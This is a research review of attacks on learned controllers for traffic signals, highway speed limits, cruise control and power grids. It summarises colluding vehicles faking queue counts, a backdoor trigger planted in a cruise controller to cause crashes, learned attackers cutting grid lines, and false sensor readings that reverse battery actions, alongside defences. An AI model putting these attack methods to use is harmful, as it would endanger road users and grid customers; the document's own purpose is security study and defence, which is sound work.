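It is hard to tell how widely learned control is used at intersections. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) mentions that Alibaba's City Brain manages traffic in more than 20 Chinese cities, but does not say that it uses reinforcement learning to set signals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* says several challenges remain before learned signal control is ready for use on real roads.

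The evidence from highways is much better. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to slow drivers down before they reach a queue. It went live on 8 March 2024 and was still running a year later. Each of the 67 overhead gantries has its own controller, and all the controllers use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each controller takes in traffic speeds and densities from two radar sensors, along with the limit planned for the next gantry downstream, and chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

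Fixed rules restrict the speed limits that the gantries can show. The limit must not drop by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next, so if the downstream gantry is due to show 40, the program rules out 60 and 70 at the one before it. Other rules keep the limit close to the actual speed of traffic and below the legal maximum, and smooth out sequences such as 30, 60, 50.

The paper reports that the gantries displayed the policy's choices unchanged up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes 12 gantries with a legal maximum below 70. With those included, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged in 81% of westbound decisions and 87% of eastbound ones. The rules changed decisions more often in heavy traffic. In the eastbound peak, they changed 13.5% of decisions even with the 12 gantries excluded.

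Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with an earlier rule-based program by tracing virtual drivers through recorded morning traffic. When traffic slower than 30 mph lay ahead, the policy posted the 30 mph limit in time in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the older program. The two had almost the same rate of false warnings. The policy also responded to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the older program took just over two minutes.

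The crash figures are weaker evidence. In the first year of variable limits, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month at places and times when the system showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one had it been running the year before. Crashes at all other places and times rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper's headline reduction of 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The learned policy also controlled the limits for less than four months of that year, and the data do not separate its results from those of the older program.

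In an earlier test on the same highway, the controllers were inside the cars. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES project put 100 Nissan Rogues on I-24, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. The cars were meant to damp stop-and-go waves, or "phantom jams", which *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) says arise naturally from the way people drive. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the CIRCLES test the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic, and says the cars ran controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

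*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's learned cruise controller. The controller chooses an acceleration based on the car's own speed, the speed and distance of the car in front, and target speeds for the road up to a kilometre ahead, which are based on traffic data about three minutes old. Training penalised fuel use by the car and the 24 vehicles behind it, as well as harsh acceleration and gaps that were too small or too large. A failsafe outside the policy applies the strongest permitted braking if the car is within six seconds of hitting the one in front.

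In simulation, this controller cut fuel use by more than 15% in traffic with many waves when 4% of vehicles used it. Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, says that the cars in the road test made up about 5% of traffic, smoothed the waves and reduced fuel use, but it gives no figure for the saving. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) adds that the project's energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of its energy models. The project also used several control algorithms, some of them not learned. *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* (2025) reports that a single car with a hand-designed rule damped waves during the same test, so learning may not be necessary for smoothing traffic.

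### Failures without an attacker

When a sensor fails, a learned controller needs a substitute for the missing reading. The I-24 system interpolates between the readings it has. If the sensors on either side of a failed one both read 65 mph, the system fills in 65 mph, even if a short queue has formed between them. Zhang and colleagues give no separate results for periods with missing data. Lichtlé and colleagues tested a related loss of data in simulation and found that their cruise controller still worked without the information about traffic further ahead.

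A failed detector could do more harm at an intersection. If it reports a queue of zero, the policy receives the same input as for an empty lane and may leave drivers waiting at a red light. Conventional signals use a maximum green time to limit the effect of the opposite fault, a detector stuck "on". Saleh and colleagues describe no such maximum for their learned controller, which can choose the same phase again every 10 seconds.

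Unusual demand is easier to study, because a researcher can add vehicles to the simulation. When Saleh and colleagues raised demand by 20% without any attack, average waiting time rose 57%, from 5.3 to 8.3 seconds, though the controller still worked. A sports event or a closed bridge could change the pattern of traffic as well as the amount, which a test that scales every flow equally does not cover. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand as a key obstacle to practical use, along with the need to retrain for each new road network.

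*Sim2Signal* (2026) provides benchmarks for the gap between simulation and real traffic, and the I-24 system is an example of that gap. Its training assumed that every gantry could show 70 mph, but twelve could not, so the rule for the legal maximum had to correct 16% of all westbound decisions. The fault was harmless because engineers knew about it and had a rule ready.

On the real road, the policy appeared to miss 2% of slow traffic when Zhang and colleagues judged its warnings against the radar readings it used as input, but 11.4% when they used footage from 276 roadside cameras. The radar readings are averaged over all lanes and 90 seconds, which smooths out short slowdowns, so the same events were missing from both the policy's input and the test data. With camera data as its input, the same policy would have missed 6%. A city that checks a learned controller only against the controller's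 own sensors could also underestimate how much it misses.

### The 2018 attacks and the hidden trigger

Attacks on signals that rely on vehicles' reports began before those signals used learning. In 2018, Chen and colleagues described a congestion attack on a connected-vehicle system, in which vehicles radio their positions and speeds to a signal that calculates its timings by optimisation. The same year, Feng and colleagues looked for the false reports that would cause the most delay across a network. Qu and colleagues object that Feng's attack assumed advance knowledge of how the signals made decisions.

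A learned policy can also have a fault built into it. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) hid one in the controller of a simulated car on a 230-metre circular track with 21 vehicles. With only human drivers, stop-and-go waves formed on their own. A car with a learned controller without the hidden fault removed them in about 50 seconds.

Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies the trained model. They retrained the benign controller on 80,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 malicious ones, each of which paired a harmful action with a trigger, a rare but plausible combination of speeds and distance. The attacker causes the harmful action by driving the car in front to recreate the trigger.

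One trigger caused a crash, which the attacker could use for an insurance claim. It was centred on the car with the learned controller moving at 4.0 metres per second, 2.4 metres behind a car moving at 2.0 metres per second. The unaltered controller braked hard in this situation, but the altered one accelerated and hit the car in front within a second. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. Another trigger made the car brake suddenly on an open stretch and speed up again soon after, and the waves returned about 25 seconds after the first braking.

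Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the fault. Without the trigger, the altered controller removed waves as before, and its total reward was at most 1% lower than the original's. Wang and colleagues tried two methods for finding planted training data, which look for statistical outliers or for examples that produce unusual activity inside the network. Neither could separate the triggers from ordinary examples. The attacker had chosen triggers that were less unusual than the most extreme 1% of genuine traffic.

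Every speed and distance the controller receives during this attack is accurate, so authenticated messages and perfect sensors would not prevent it. A residual check would have no false readings to detect.

### Vehicles that claim to be ten

Qu and colleagues simulated vehicles that colluded to get through traffic lights faster. The simulation used the road network of Monaco, with 30 signalised intersections and 493 vehicles. A learned policy, which the vehicles could not inspect, controlled the signals using traffic counts based on the vehicles' own reports. Thirty vehicles colluded, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles, which in practice would require several digital certificates per vehicle.

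Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the colluders to decide how many vehicles to claim and to coordinate with each other when they wanted different lights. They compared the learned strategy with simpler rules.

| What the colluders reported | Colluders' average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always five vehicles | 4.6 s | 34.5 s |
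| Always ten vehicles | 1.95 s | 37.6 s |
| A random number up to ten | 3.1 s | 34.7 s |
| A learned number | 1.15 s | 40.9 s |

The learned strategy beat every other, as the paper emphasises, but its small advantage over a fixed strategy matters more to a defender. Always claiming to be ten vehicles required no training and gave 94% of the learned strategy's time saving. Learning saved another 0.8 seconds on a journey of about 70 seconds.

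With the learned strategy, 30 colluding vehicles saved about 14 seconds each, while 463 other vehicles lost about 16 seconds each. In total, the others lost roughly 17 seconds for every second the colluders saved. Each colluder saved less time as more vehicles joined the collusion.

One defence the paper suggests is to update the signals' policy often, since the colluders needed many simulated episodes to learn how to exploit it. This moving target defence could work against the learned strategy, but it would probably do little against a vehicle that always reports itself as ten vehicles, because that tactic doesn't depend on having learned the policy. Stricter certification, which Qu and colleagues also recommend, would stop both.

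### False queues at a Cologne intersection

Saleh and colleagues investigated how little an attacker needs to know. They simulated the learned controller described earlier at a real intersection in Cologne, taking the layout and calibrated traffic demand from a standard benchmark. The study was done only in simulation, and nobody has reported that the real intersection uses such a controller.

The attacker is on the northern approach and sees only the current signal phase and that approach's two lanes, which supply 4 of the controller's 16 inputs. The attacker cannot read the policy's weights and can only add false vehicles to the two lanes' reported queues, up to a budget of 4, 10 or 20 per lane.

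To choose the false numbers, the attacker first watches the signal in ordinary traffic and trains a neural network to imitate it. This copy predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on reports from all approaches. At each decision, the attacker calculates which increase in the reported queues is most likely to change the copy's choice, and sends that increase to the real controller.

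Average waiting time rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with 10 false vehicles per lane and to 27.2 with 20. The table also gives results for other ways of choosing the false numbers and for the fixed schedule, which uses no reports.

| Method | 10 per lane | 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, own approach only | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitation, all approaches visible | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always report the longest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
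| Random false queues | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Policy's weights known, same restrictions | 17.0 s | not reported |
| Policy's weights known, no realizability limits | 56.4 s | not reported |
| Fixed schedule, no attack possible through reports | 38.9 s | 38.9 s |

Knowing the policy's weights made a realizable attack barely more harmful. In the separate set of ten simulations that tested the two attacks with known weights, the imitation attack reached 16.4 seconds, and full access to the weights added about 0.6 seconds, which is within the noise. A rule that needs no copy of the policy, no weights and no observation of the signal did at least as much harm as either approach.

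This is because the attacker can change only two numbers, and can only increase them, so there is little left to calculate. The imitation attack usually raised them to the maximum anyway. The copy does let the attacker attack less often, at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and seek green lights instead of general disruption. A different method, designed to attack only at critical moments, found them at only 4% of decisions and had no effect on waiting times.

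The attack gives the northern approach too much green time. Its share rose from 46% to 66% with 10 false vehicles per lane and to 72% with 20. The signal also changed less often, so the extra delay did not come from time lost to yellow. With 10 false vehicles per lane, average waiting time rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three approaches and fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's own. Because the attacker saves only half a second, someone who wanted to cause disruption would have a better reason to attack this intersection than someone in a hurry.

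Under the worst realizable attack, the average wait was 28.4 seconds, compared with 38.9 under the fixed schedule. Only the attack that ignored realizability, by changing every input in either direction, raised the average wait above the fixed schedule's. On these numbers, a city that replaced this fixed schedule with the learned controller would have shorter waits on average even if the attack never stopped. This depends on how good the fixed schedule was, however, and Saleh and colleagues did not compare the controller with a detector-based signal. The attack also spreads the delay unevenly, which the average does not show.

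The results held when demand was 20% lower or higher. The attack was proportionally worst on quiet roads, where 20 false vehicles per lane multiplied the waiting time by 7.1, compared with 3.2 on busy roads. Saleh and colleagues also trained five more controllers in the same way and attacked them with 10 false vehicles per lane. The average wait across the five rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual controllers ranging from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds under attack. The controller in the main results was more vulnerable than any of these five, with a wait of 15.4 seconds.

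These results come from one simulated intersection with no neighbouring signals. On a network, the signals downstream might absorb the disruption or spread it. It is also uncertain how easily one person could produce the false queues. The study by Saleh and colleagues does not claim that one authenticated car could pass for 20. It assumes that the attacker controls the summary report for a whole approach, either through a compromised reporting device or by inventing vehicles that the system accepts as real.

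### Whether the channel or the policy is the weakness

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in the channel that carries the reports, not in the policy. The Monaco results also suggest this, since colluders there made nearly all their gains with a fixed rule. So do the 2018 attacks on signals without learning and the non-existent bicycles that Dutch researchers reported to real traffic lights in 2020. If a signal is designed to give green to long queues, anyone who can fake a queue can get a green light, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a program learned it.

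But the policy affects how much damage a false queue does. The Cologne controllers shared a design, a training method and a reporting channel, but the same budget of false vehicles added about 10 seconds to the average wait under one policy and less than 5 under another. A maximum green time would presumably also have reduced the harm. Saleh and colleagues did not send the same false queues to a conventional detector-based signal at the same intersection, which would have separated the two explanations.

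Which attacks are realizable also depends on where the attacker gets in. A car on the northern approach can only add vehicles to its own queue, but an intruder in the roadside computer that assembles the reports could change all 16 numbers. Such an intruder could realistically produce the 56-second result, and could do far more harm if they knew the policy. The policy's weaknesses remain even when the attacker's access is too narrow to exploit them.

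Security research on learned driving has concentrated on attacks on the policy. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys 86 studies and divides attacks into those that interfere with training and those that act on a trained policy. It excludes attacks on a vehicle's perception components. This division suits attacks that use a hidden trigger, but it is less useful to a city whose traffic signals rely on unverified reports from vehicles.

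For a city that plans to rely on vehicle reports, securing the channel looks like the better first investment, because it protects against attackers with no special knowledge. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a reported queue grows faster than is physically possible. A lane typically delivers about one vehicle every two seconds, so a report that a queue gained 20 vehicles in one 10-second interval is plainly false. But an attacker could add five vehicles per interval and reach 20 in 40 seconds, much like the slow bias that evades a residual check. Comparing the reports with an independent roadside detector would be harder to evade. The city could also train the policy to withstand false data.

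None of these channel defences would help against Wang and colleagues' hidden trigger, but a simple check on the policy's actions might. Lichtlé and colleagues' failsafe divides the gap to the car in front by the closing speed, after slightly exaggerating the learned car's own speed. At the centre of the crash trigger, that gives

$$\frac{2.36}{4.02 \times \frac{34}{30} + 1 - 1.99} \approx 0.7\ \text{seconds}$$

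which is far below the six-second limit, so the failsafe would have overridden the planted acceleration and braked. It would not have stopped the congestion attack, whose first planted action was to brake, because the failsafe does not prevent a car from braking.

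## Learned controllers for power grids and how they have been made to fail, since 2019

Learned control has run on a public highway since 2024. The grid operators' documents discussed below describe no such deployment on a power grid, so the evidence on attacks comes from simulation.

Researchers have used learned controllers for three main tasks on the grid: rerouting power by switching lines and substation connections, keeping voltages within limits, and controlling when batteries charge and how much electricity buildings draw.

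### What operators use

A large substation has two or more busbars, the metal bars to which lines and generators connect. Moving a line from one bar to another changes the paths that power takes, which can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. But there are far too many combinations for staff to search by hand.

Control centres already use software for this search. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's grid operator, found partly developed tools in operation at 13 transmission operators. Most of these tools advise staff, who decide whether to act. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning, and NESO describes that work as early but promising. NESO also lists weaknesses of machine learning, including fragility when the network changes, lower accuracy on unfamiliar data and vulnerability to altered inputs.

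Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe one of the advisory tools, which the Dutch operator TenneT uses for part of its 110 kV grid. Each evening, the tool calculates approximate power flows for the next day for every permitted layout of nine substations. It then searches for good sequences of layouts, checks 20 to 30 of them with a full power flow calculation and shows them to the operators, who choose among them. The tool uses search and optimisation and has no trained policy.

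According to *Optimizer Autopilot* (Swissgrid, 2026), the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid has used a program of that name since 2025 to automatically activate control energy, the power that a grid operator buys at short notice when supply and demand diverge. The program chooses which market to buy in while staff keep an overview. Swissgrid calls this artificial intelligence but does not specify the method, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning controls a grid. False readings could make the program act wrongly whatever method it uses.

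*Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German research project that uses reinforcement learning, along with other methods, to choose grid layouts. A tool that makes recommendations in a control room is still a future aim.

### The competitions

Much of the research on learned switching comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE helps organise. The 2019 edition used a grid of 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) compared two of the submitted agents with an oracle whose score it set at 100. The agents averaged about 43 and 72 over ten scenarios.

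*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder competition of 2020. Each run simulates a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. The agent sees the complete state of the grid and can choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, or pay to change generator output. It can also test an action in a simulator before taking it. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends as soon as any customer loses power.

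A run scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs. In one of the two tracks, an opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track had no opponent but tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of energy sources.

A learned agent from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.3 against the opponent and 51.1 on unfamiliar energy mixes. Its lead over conventional methods was much larger against the opponent, where the best entry without learning scored 41.4. On unfamiliar energy mixes, a simple expert system that simulated 200 preselected actions came second with 49.3. All of the top ten learned agents also checked their proposals in the simulator before acting.

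### An attacker that learns which line to cut

The 2020 opponent followed a fixed rule. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced it with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the attacker on Baidu's agent and on an agent from the Korean university KAIST that had won another L2RPN competition in 2020.

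The attacker is a neural network that takes the state of the grid as input and picks a line to disconnect. The simulator cuts the line, the agent responds, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. Training makes the attacker more likely to repeat cuts that greatly reduce the agent's reward, while the agent's policy stays fixed. Training requires running the agent many times, but it doesn't require calculating anything from the agent's weights.

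Pan and colleagues let the attacker strike only once every 50 steps (about four hours) and choose from only about a sixth of the lines. They also excluded as targets any lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout whatever the agent did. For comparison, they tested an attacker that chose lines at random and another that favoured heavily loaded ones. The table shows averages over ten scenarios, each lasting up to 864 steps (three days), on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines.

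| Attacker | KAIST agent's score | Steps KAIST agent survived | Steps Baidu agent survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | −67.6 | 55 | 104 |
| Favours loaded lines | −69.7 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | −80.8 | 35 | 7 |

The learned attacker usually needed to cut only one line to cause a blackout. Random cuts alone reduced the KAIST agent's survival from 738 steps to 55, and the learned attacker reduced it by only another 20. The difference between the two attacks was larger for Baidu's agent, which lasted almost nine hours under random attack and 35 minutes under the learned one. Baidu's agent coped better with cuts to heavily loaded lines than with random cuts, possibly because its designers had prepared it for an opponent that preferred heavily loaded lines.

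Attackers also succeeded against agents they had not trained against. An attacker trained against the KAIST agent lowered the score of another team's agent, Nanyang, from 2.7 to −64.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's code is not a sufficient defence. An attacker trained against a weak agent did less damage, reducing the KAIST agent's score from 47.9 to −23.1, whereas one trained against the KAIST agent itself reduced it to −81.7.

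The Nanyang agent scored much lower than the KAIST agent without an attack but did better under two of the three attackers, so an operator who chose between them on ordinary performance would have picked the more fragile one.

Pan and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which the agent trains against a simulated attacker. They trained the KAIST agent normally for 100 rounds, then for 100 more against the learned attacker, which they kept fixed. The "before" figures come from a separate set of evaluations and differ slightly from those above.

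| Attacker in the test | Before: score and steps | After: score and steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2, 738 steps | 56.3, 864 steps |
| Random | −72.1, 65 steps | −24.1, 308 steps |
| Favours loaded lines | −72.9, 44 steps | −16.3, 419 steps |
| Learned | −76.5, 46 steps | −39.0, 333 steps |

When it was not under attack, the retrained agent completed every scenario, so greater robustness did not reduce its ordinary performance here. Under the learned attack, it kept the grid running for about 28 hours instead of four, still well short of three days. Training against random cuts did not help against the learned attacker, which then caused a blackout after 24 steps on average. Pan and colleagues left to future work further rounds in which the attacker would adapt to the retrained agent.

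This attack disconnects real lines and leaves the agent's observations accurate. Any controller, learned or not, would have faced the same damaged grid. Pan and colleagues did not test a conventional controller or an agent that does nothing under attack, so their results do not show how much of the collapse was due to learning.

### The 2026 competition

Engineering knowledge has remained important in the competitions. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) notes that successful entries typically combine expert rules, learned agents and simulation, and that an expert system came second in 2021. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports that the top entries shifted towards staged training and tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology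 Control* (2026) uses an adaptation of the 2023 winner as a strong baseline for a 118-node grid, and describes it as highly specialised engineering.

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered the latest competition with a controller that uses no learned policy. It generates candidate actions by optimisation and from a library, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of the 208 week-long runs in the final test, scored 64.4, and ranked among the top five entries on the evaluation leaderboard. Scores from 2026 and 2020 are not directly comparable, because a fifth of the 2026 score depends on the share of available renewable energy the controller uses.

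Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned components. One that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-designed ranking. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The researchers caution that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learned control in general.

The opponent in 2026 was still a fixed program. In each of three regions, it waited about 30 hours on average, then disconnected one line from a list for about two hours. The most heavily loaded line on the list was four times as likely to be chosen as the least loaded, or 30% against 7.5% in a region with six listed lines.

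The opponent also cancels its attack if any line on the region's list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller exploits this rule by keeping one listed line disconnected in each region. In 764 local test runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706. They acknowledge that fewer attacks do not mean the controller withstands attacks better. A real attacker could choose another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity.

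The 679 completed runs are the more useful result for security. A hand-built controller that did not deliberately open those lines finished 89% of the weeks, with about three attacks per run, while an agent that did nothing finished 20%. This is good evidence that conventional methods can cope with moderately targeted line cuts, but not that they would survive Pan and colleagues' attacker. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose testing against adversaries that adapt their timing and targets.

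None of these opponents falsifies data. If one did, both the hand-built controller and the learned agents that check their actions in a simulator would start their simulations from a false state. Simulating an action can show whether it is a bad choice for the grid as reported, but it does not protect against false data.

### False readings that make a battery do the opposite

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the effect of false observations on an agent that controls one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded weather and electricity demand. Each hour the agent reads 31 values, such as temperature, price and battery charge, and decides how much to charge or discharge the battery. Without an attack, an agent with 20 possible actions cut the building's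 use of grid electricity by 12% compared with having no agent.

Ordinary attacks on neural networks are designed to find the smallest input change that alters the output. They changed about 99% of the agent's actions but raised electricity use only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most of the new actions were close to the original ones, such as charging slightly more. Forcing the worst possible action every hour raised use to 3.27, but this required changing the temperature readings by several degrees, which would be easy to notice.

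The bifurcation method instead directs the attack at reversing the agent's action. Suppose the network scores "charge a little" at 5.0, "charge a lot" at 4.8 and the best discharge action at 3.0. An ordinary attack succeeds once it closes the 0.2 gap between the two charge actions. The bifurcation method adds a layer that keeps only the best charge score and the best discharge score, 5.0 and 3.0, so the attack succeeds only if discharging overtakes charging. For an agent that outputs a single continuous number y, the layer outputs y and −y, and the attack pushes y towards the opposite sign.

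In either case, a white-box attacker makes many small adjustments while keeping every reading within a set distance of its true value. The table gives results for a distance of 0.05, about 5% of the range for most readings. Electricity use and peaks are relative to a building without the agent.

| Agent and attack | Electricity use | Daily peak | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous output, ordinary | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% |
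| Continuous output, bifurcation | 1.24 | 1.93 | 96% |
| 20 fixed actions, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 20 fixed actions, bifurcation | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26% |

With the bifurcation method, the continuous agent nearly doubled the building's daily peaks and raised its electricity use 24% above what it would have been without the agent. The agent with fixed actions still saved some electricity. Because the two agents used different learning algorithms, Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a continuous version of the second one. It was vulnerable too, which suggests that the continuous output is the main weakness. Using fixed actions barely reduced ordinary performance.

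A stealthier version of the attack limited most changes to 0.03 and did not alter the clock or solar readings. It still raised the continuous agent's electricity use by nearly 10%. A statistical test could not distinguish the false readings from the true ones by their values alone, but it could by their changes from one hour to the next. The test used the true readings for comparison, which a real defender would not have.

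A black-box attacker can calculate the false readings by using an imitation of the agent, as at the Cologne intersection. With this method, changes of about 0.05 to 0.06 were needed to cancel the benefit of the continuous agents, and 0.13 for the agent with fixed actions. Random errors as large as 0.2 had no significant effect, so testing with ordinary sensor noise would have missed the problem.

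Broda-Milian and colleagues did not test the same false readings on a conventional battery controller. A timer that charges at noon and discharges in the evening would be unaffected by them, just as a fixed traffic schedule is unaffected by false queues, though it would probably save less electricity than the learned agent. A rule based on the building's measured demand would be vulnerable only through the few readings it used. The learned agent reads 31 values, and each extra input gives the attacker another way to influence it. Switching the agent off would limit the damage, because electricity use would return to its baseline of 1.0. An attacker would need many such buildings, or a very large one, to threaten the wider grid.

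### False voltages

Local grids have to keep voltage close to its nominal value, commonly within 5%. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an agent to do this with hourly adjustments to solar inverters, capacitors, batteries, and transformers whose voltage ratio can change in steps. Their attacker knows the agent's weights and can alter every voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value.

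The attacker first finds the action to which the agent assigns the lowest value. It then changes the readings to make the agent more likely to choose that action, either in one large step or in 20 smaller ones, recalculating each time. In simulation, there were 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 with the single step and 5,437 with the 20 smaller steps. The single step reduced the agent's reward more, despite causing fewer violations, because the reward also counts energy losses and the wear from frequent switching. Comparing the attacks by reward alone would therefore underestimate the harm that the 20-step attack did to voltage.

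These false readings are large enough to mislead a conventional controller too. Suppose the true voltage is nominal and the reading is 10% too low. The transformers in this simulation change voltage in steps of 0.625%, so a simple rule correcting for the reading would raise the voltage by 16 steps, leaving the true voltage 10% too high. Chung and Zhang's comparison of the two attacks includes neither a conventional controller nor random errors of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the extra violations came from weaknesses in the neural network and how many would follow from any use of such bad data. In practice, many conventional devices measure voltage locally, so an attacker would have to reach them one by one.

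Attackers trained in simulation can also succeed for reasons that would not apply to a real grid. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained an attacker to find false data that disturbs frequency control. The attacker consistently targeted the same few nodes, which could help a defender decide what to protect first. But in one case it exploited a numerical instability in the simulator, and its attacks were simple enough to detect easily.

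### Tampering with training

An attacker who can alter a grid controller's training might plant a fault like the hidden trigger in the cruise controller. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which nobody tampered with, shows how little data an update can depend on. In the 2026 competition's retraining step, it could change which lines it kept open if an alternative did significantly better on ten scenarios. One alternative scored 16.5 points higher on those ten and replaced the original choice, but over the 208 validation scenarios it improved the score by only 0.78 points, which was within the noise. An attacker who could select the ten scenarios might get a harmful setting accepted.

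### Failures without an attacker

In the 2020 competition, agents trained on grids that got between 10% and 30% of their energy from renewable sources. Every leading agent failed in seven of the 24 test weeks with unfamiliar energy mixes, and all seven had a renewable share of 27% or 32%. In the track with the opponent, every leading agent failed in nine test weeks, almost all in winter, when demand was highest. Nobody knows the best possible response in such a large problem, so some of these weeks may have been impossible for any controller.

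Learned controllers also perform worse when the grid's layout changes. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to set the voltages of five generators on a simulated 14-node grid, and the agent learned to correct several violations with a single action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined GridMind, an early agent of this type. With every line in service, GridMind had learned only two combinations of settings, and one or the other worked in every scenario, so the task was too easy to show much about the agent's ability. When the tests included the loss of single lines, GridMind brought all voltages within limits in 83.8% of them.

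Conventional controllers can also rely on an outdated grid layout. A software problem on the competition platform made Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller estimate the effects of its actions from the initial layout, even after lines had opened. It still completed 91% of its runs, perhaps because it checked those estimates in a simulator that used the current layout.

Agents may also neglect whatever their reward leaves out. Baidu trained its agent on a reward that counted only how long the agent kept the grid running. None of the entrants in 2020 earned any of the 20 points for lower operating costs. Penalising an agent for breaking a limit does not guarantee that it will respect the limit. Chung and Zhang's reward penalised bad voltages, yet their agent still averaged about one violation every two hours even when it was not under attack.

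Conventional optimisers can fail in a similar way. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested one that adjusts generators, batteries and renewable output, but works with totals for each node instead of the limits of each generator. On its own it completed only 70 of 764 runs, fewer than doing nothing, and 485 runs ended because the generators could not deliver the changes it specified. The optimiser still helped as part of the full controller, which simulated each proposal before using it. Removing the optimiser from that controller reduced completed runs from 706 to 631.

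## Training controllers to withstand false data and certifying their decisions, since 2019

Errors of about 5% in a learned battery agent's readings were enough to make it discharge when it should have charged. Since 2019, researchers have looked for ways to train policies to be less sensitive to such errors, and to prove how much false data a trained policy can withstand. They have mostly worked with video games and simulated robots, so the numbers below can be used to compare the methods but don't measure how well they would protect a grid.

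### The formal problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the problem. The plant is in state s. The attacker picks a false state from a set B(s), which usually contains the states close to s, and the policy acts on the false one. The plant then responds to that action from its true state. The designer wants the policy π with the best return against the attacker's worst rule ν:

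$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

If the policy stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the negative of the controller's. A program can therefore learn the attack by running the policy, without access to its weights. The designer's problem against a fixed attacker is one of incomplete information, because several true states can produce the same reading.

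Without an attacker, a problem of this type has a best policy that needs only the current state and no randomness. That is no longer true once an attacker controls the readings, as a small example from the 2020 paper shows. The example has three states and two actions. One action earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the other two, and the other action does the reverse. With correct readings, the best policy earns 1 at every step, a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. An attacker who can report any state as any other makes that policy choose wrongly every time, so it earns 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 on average, with or without the attacker.

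The coin flip works because it ignores the reading, just as a fixed traffic schedule is immune to false queue readings. Always choosing the same action also ignores the reading, but one of the two actions then earns no reward from the first state, and the other earns only about a third of the maximum from any state. In some problems no policy is best from every starting state, so the designer must decide which states matter most.

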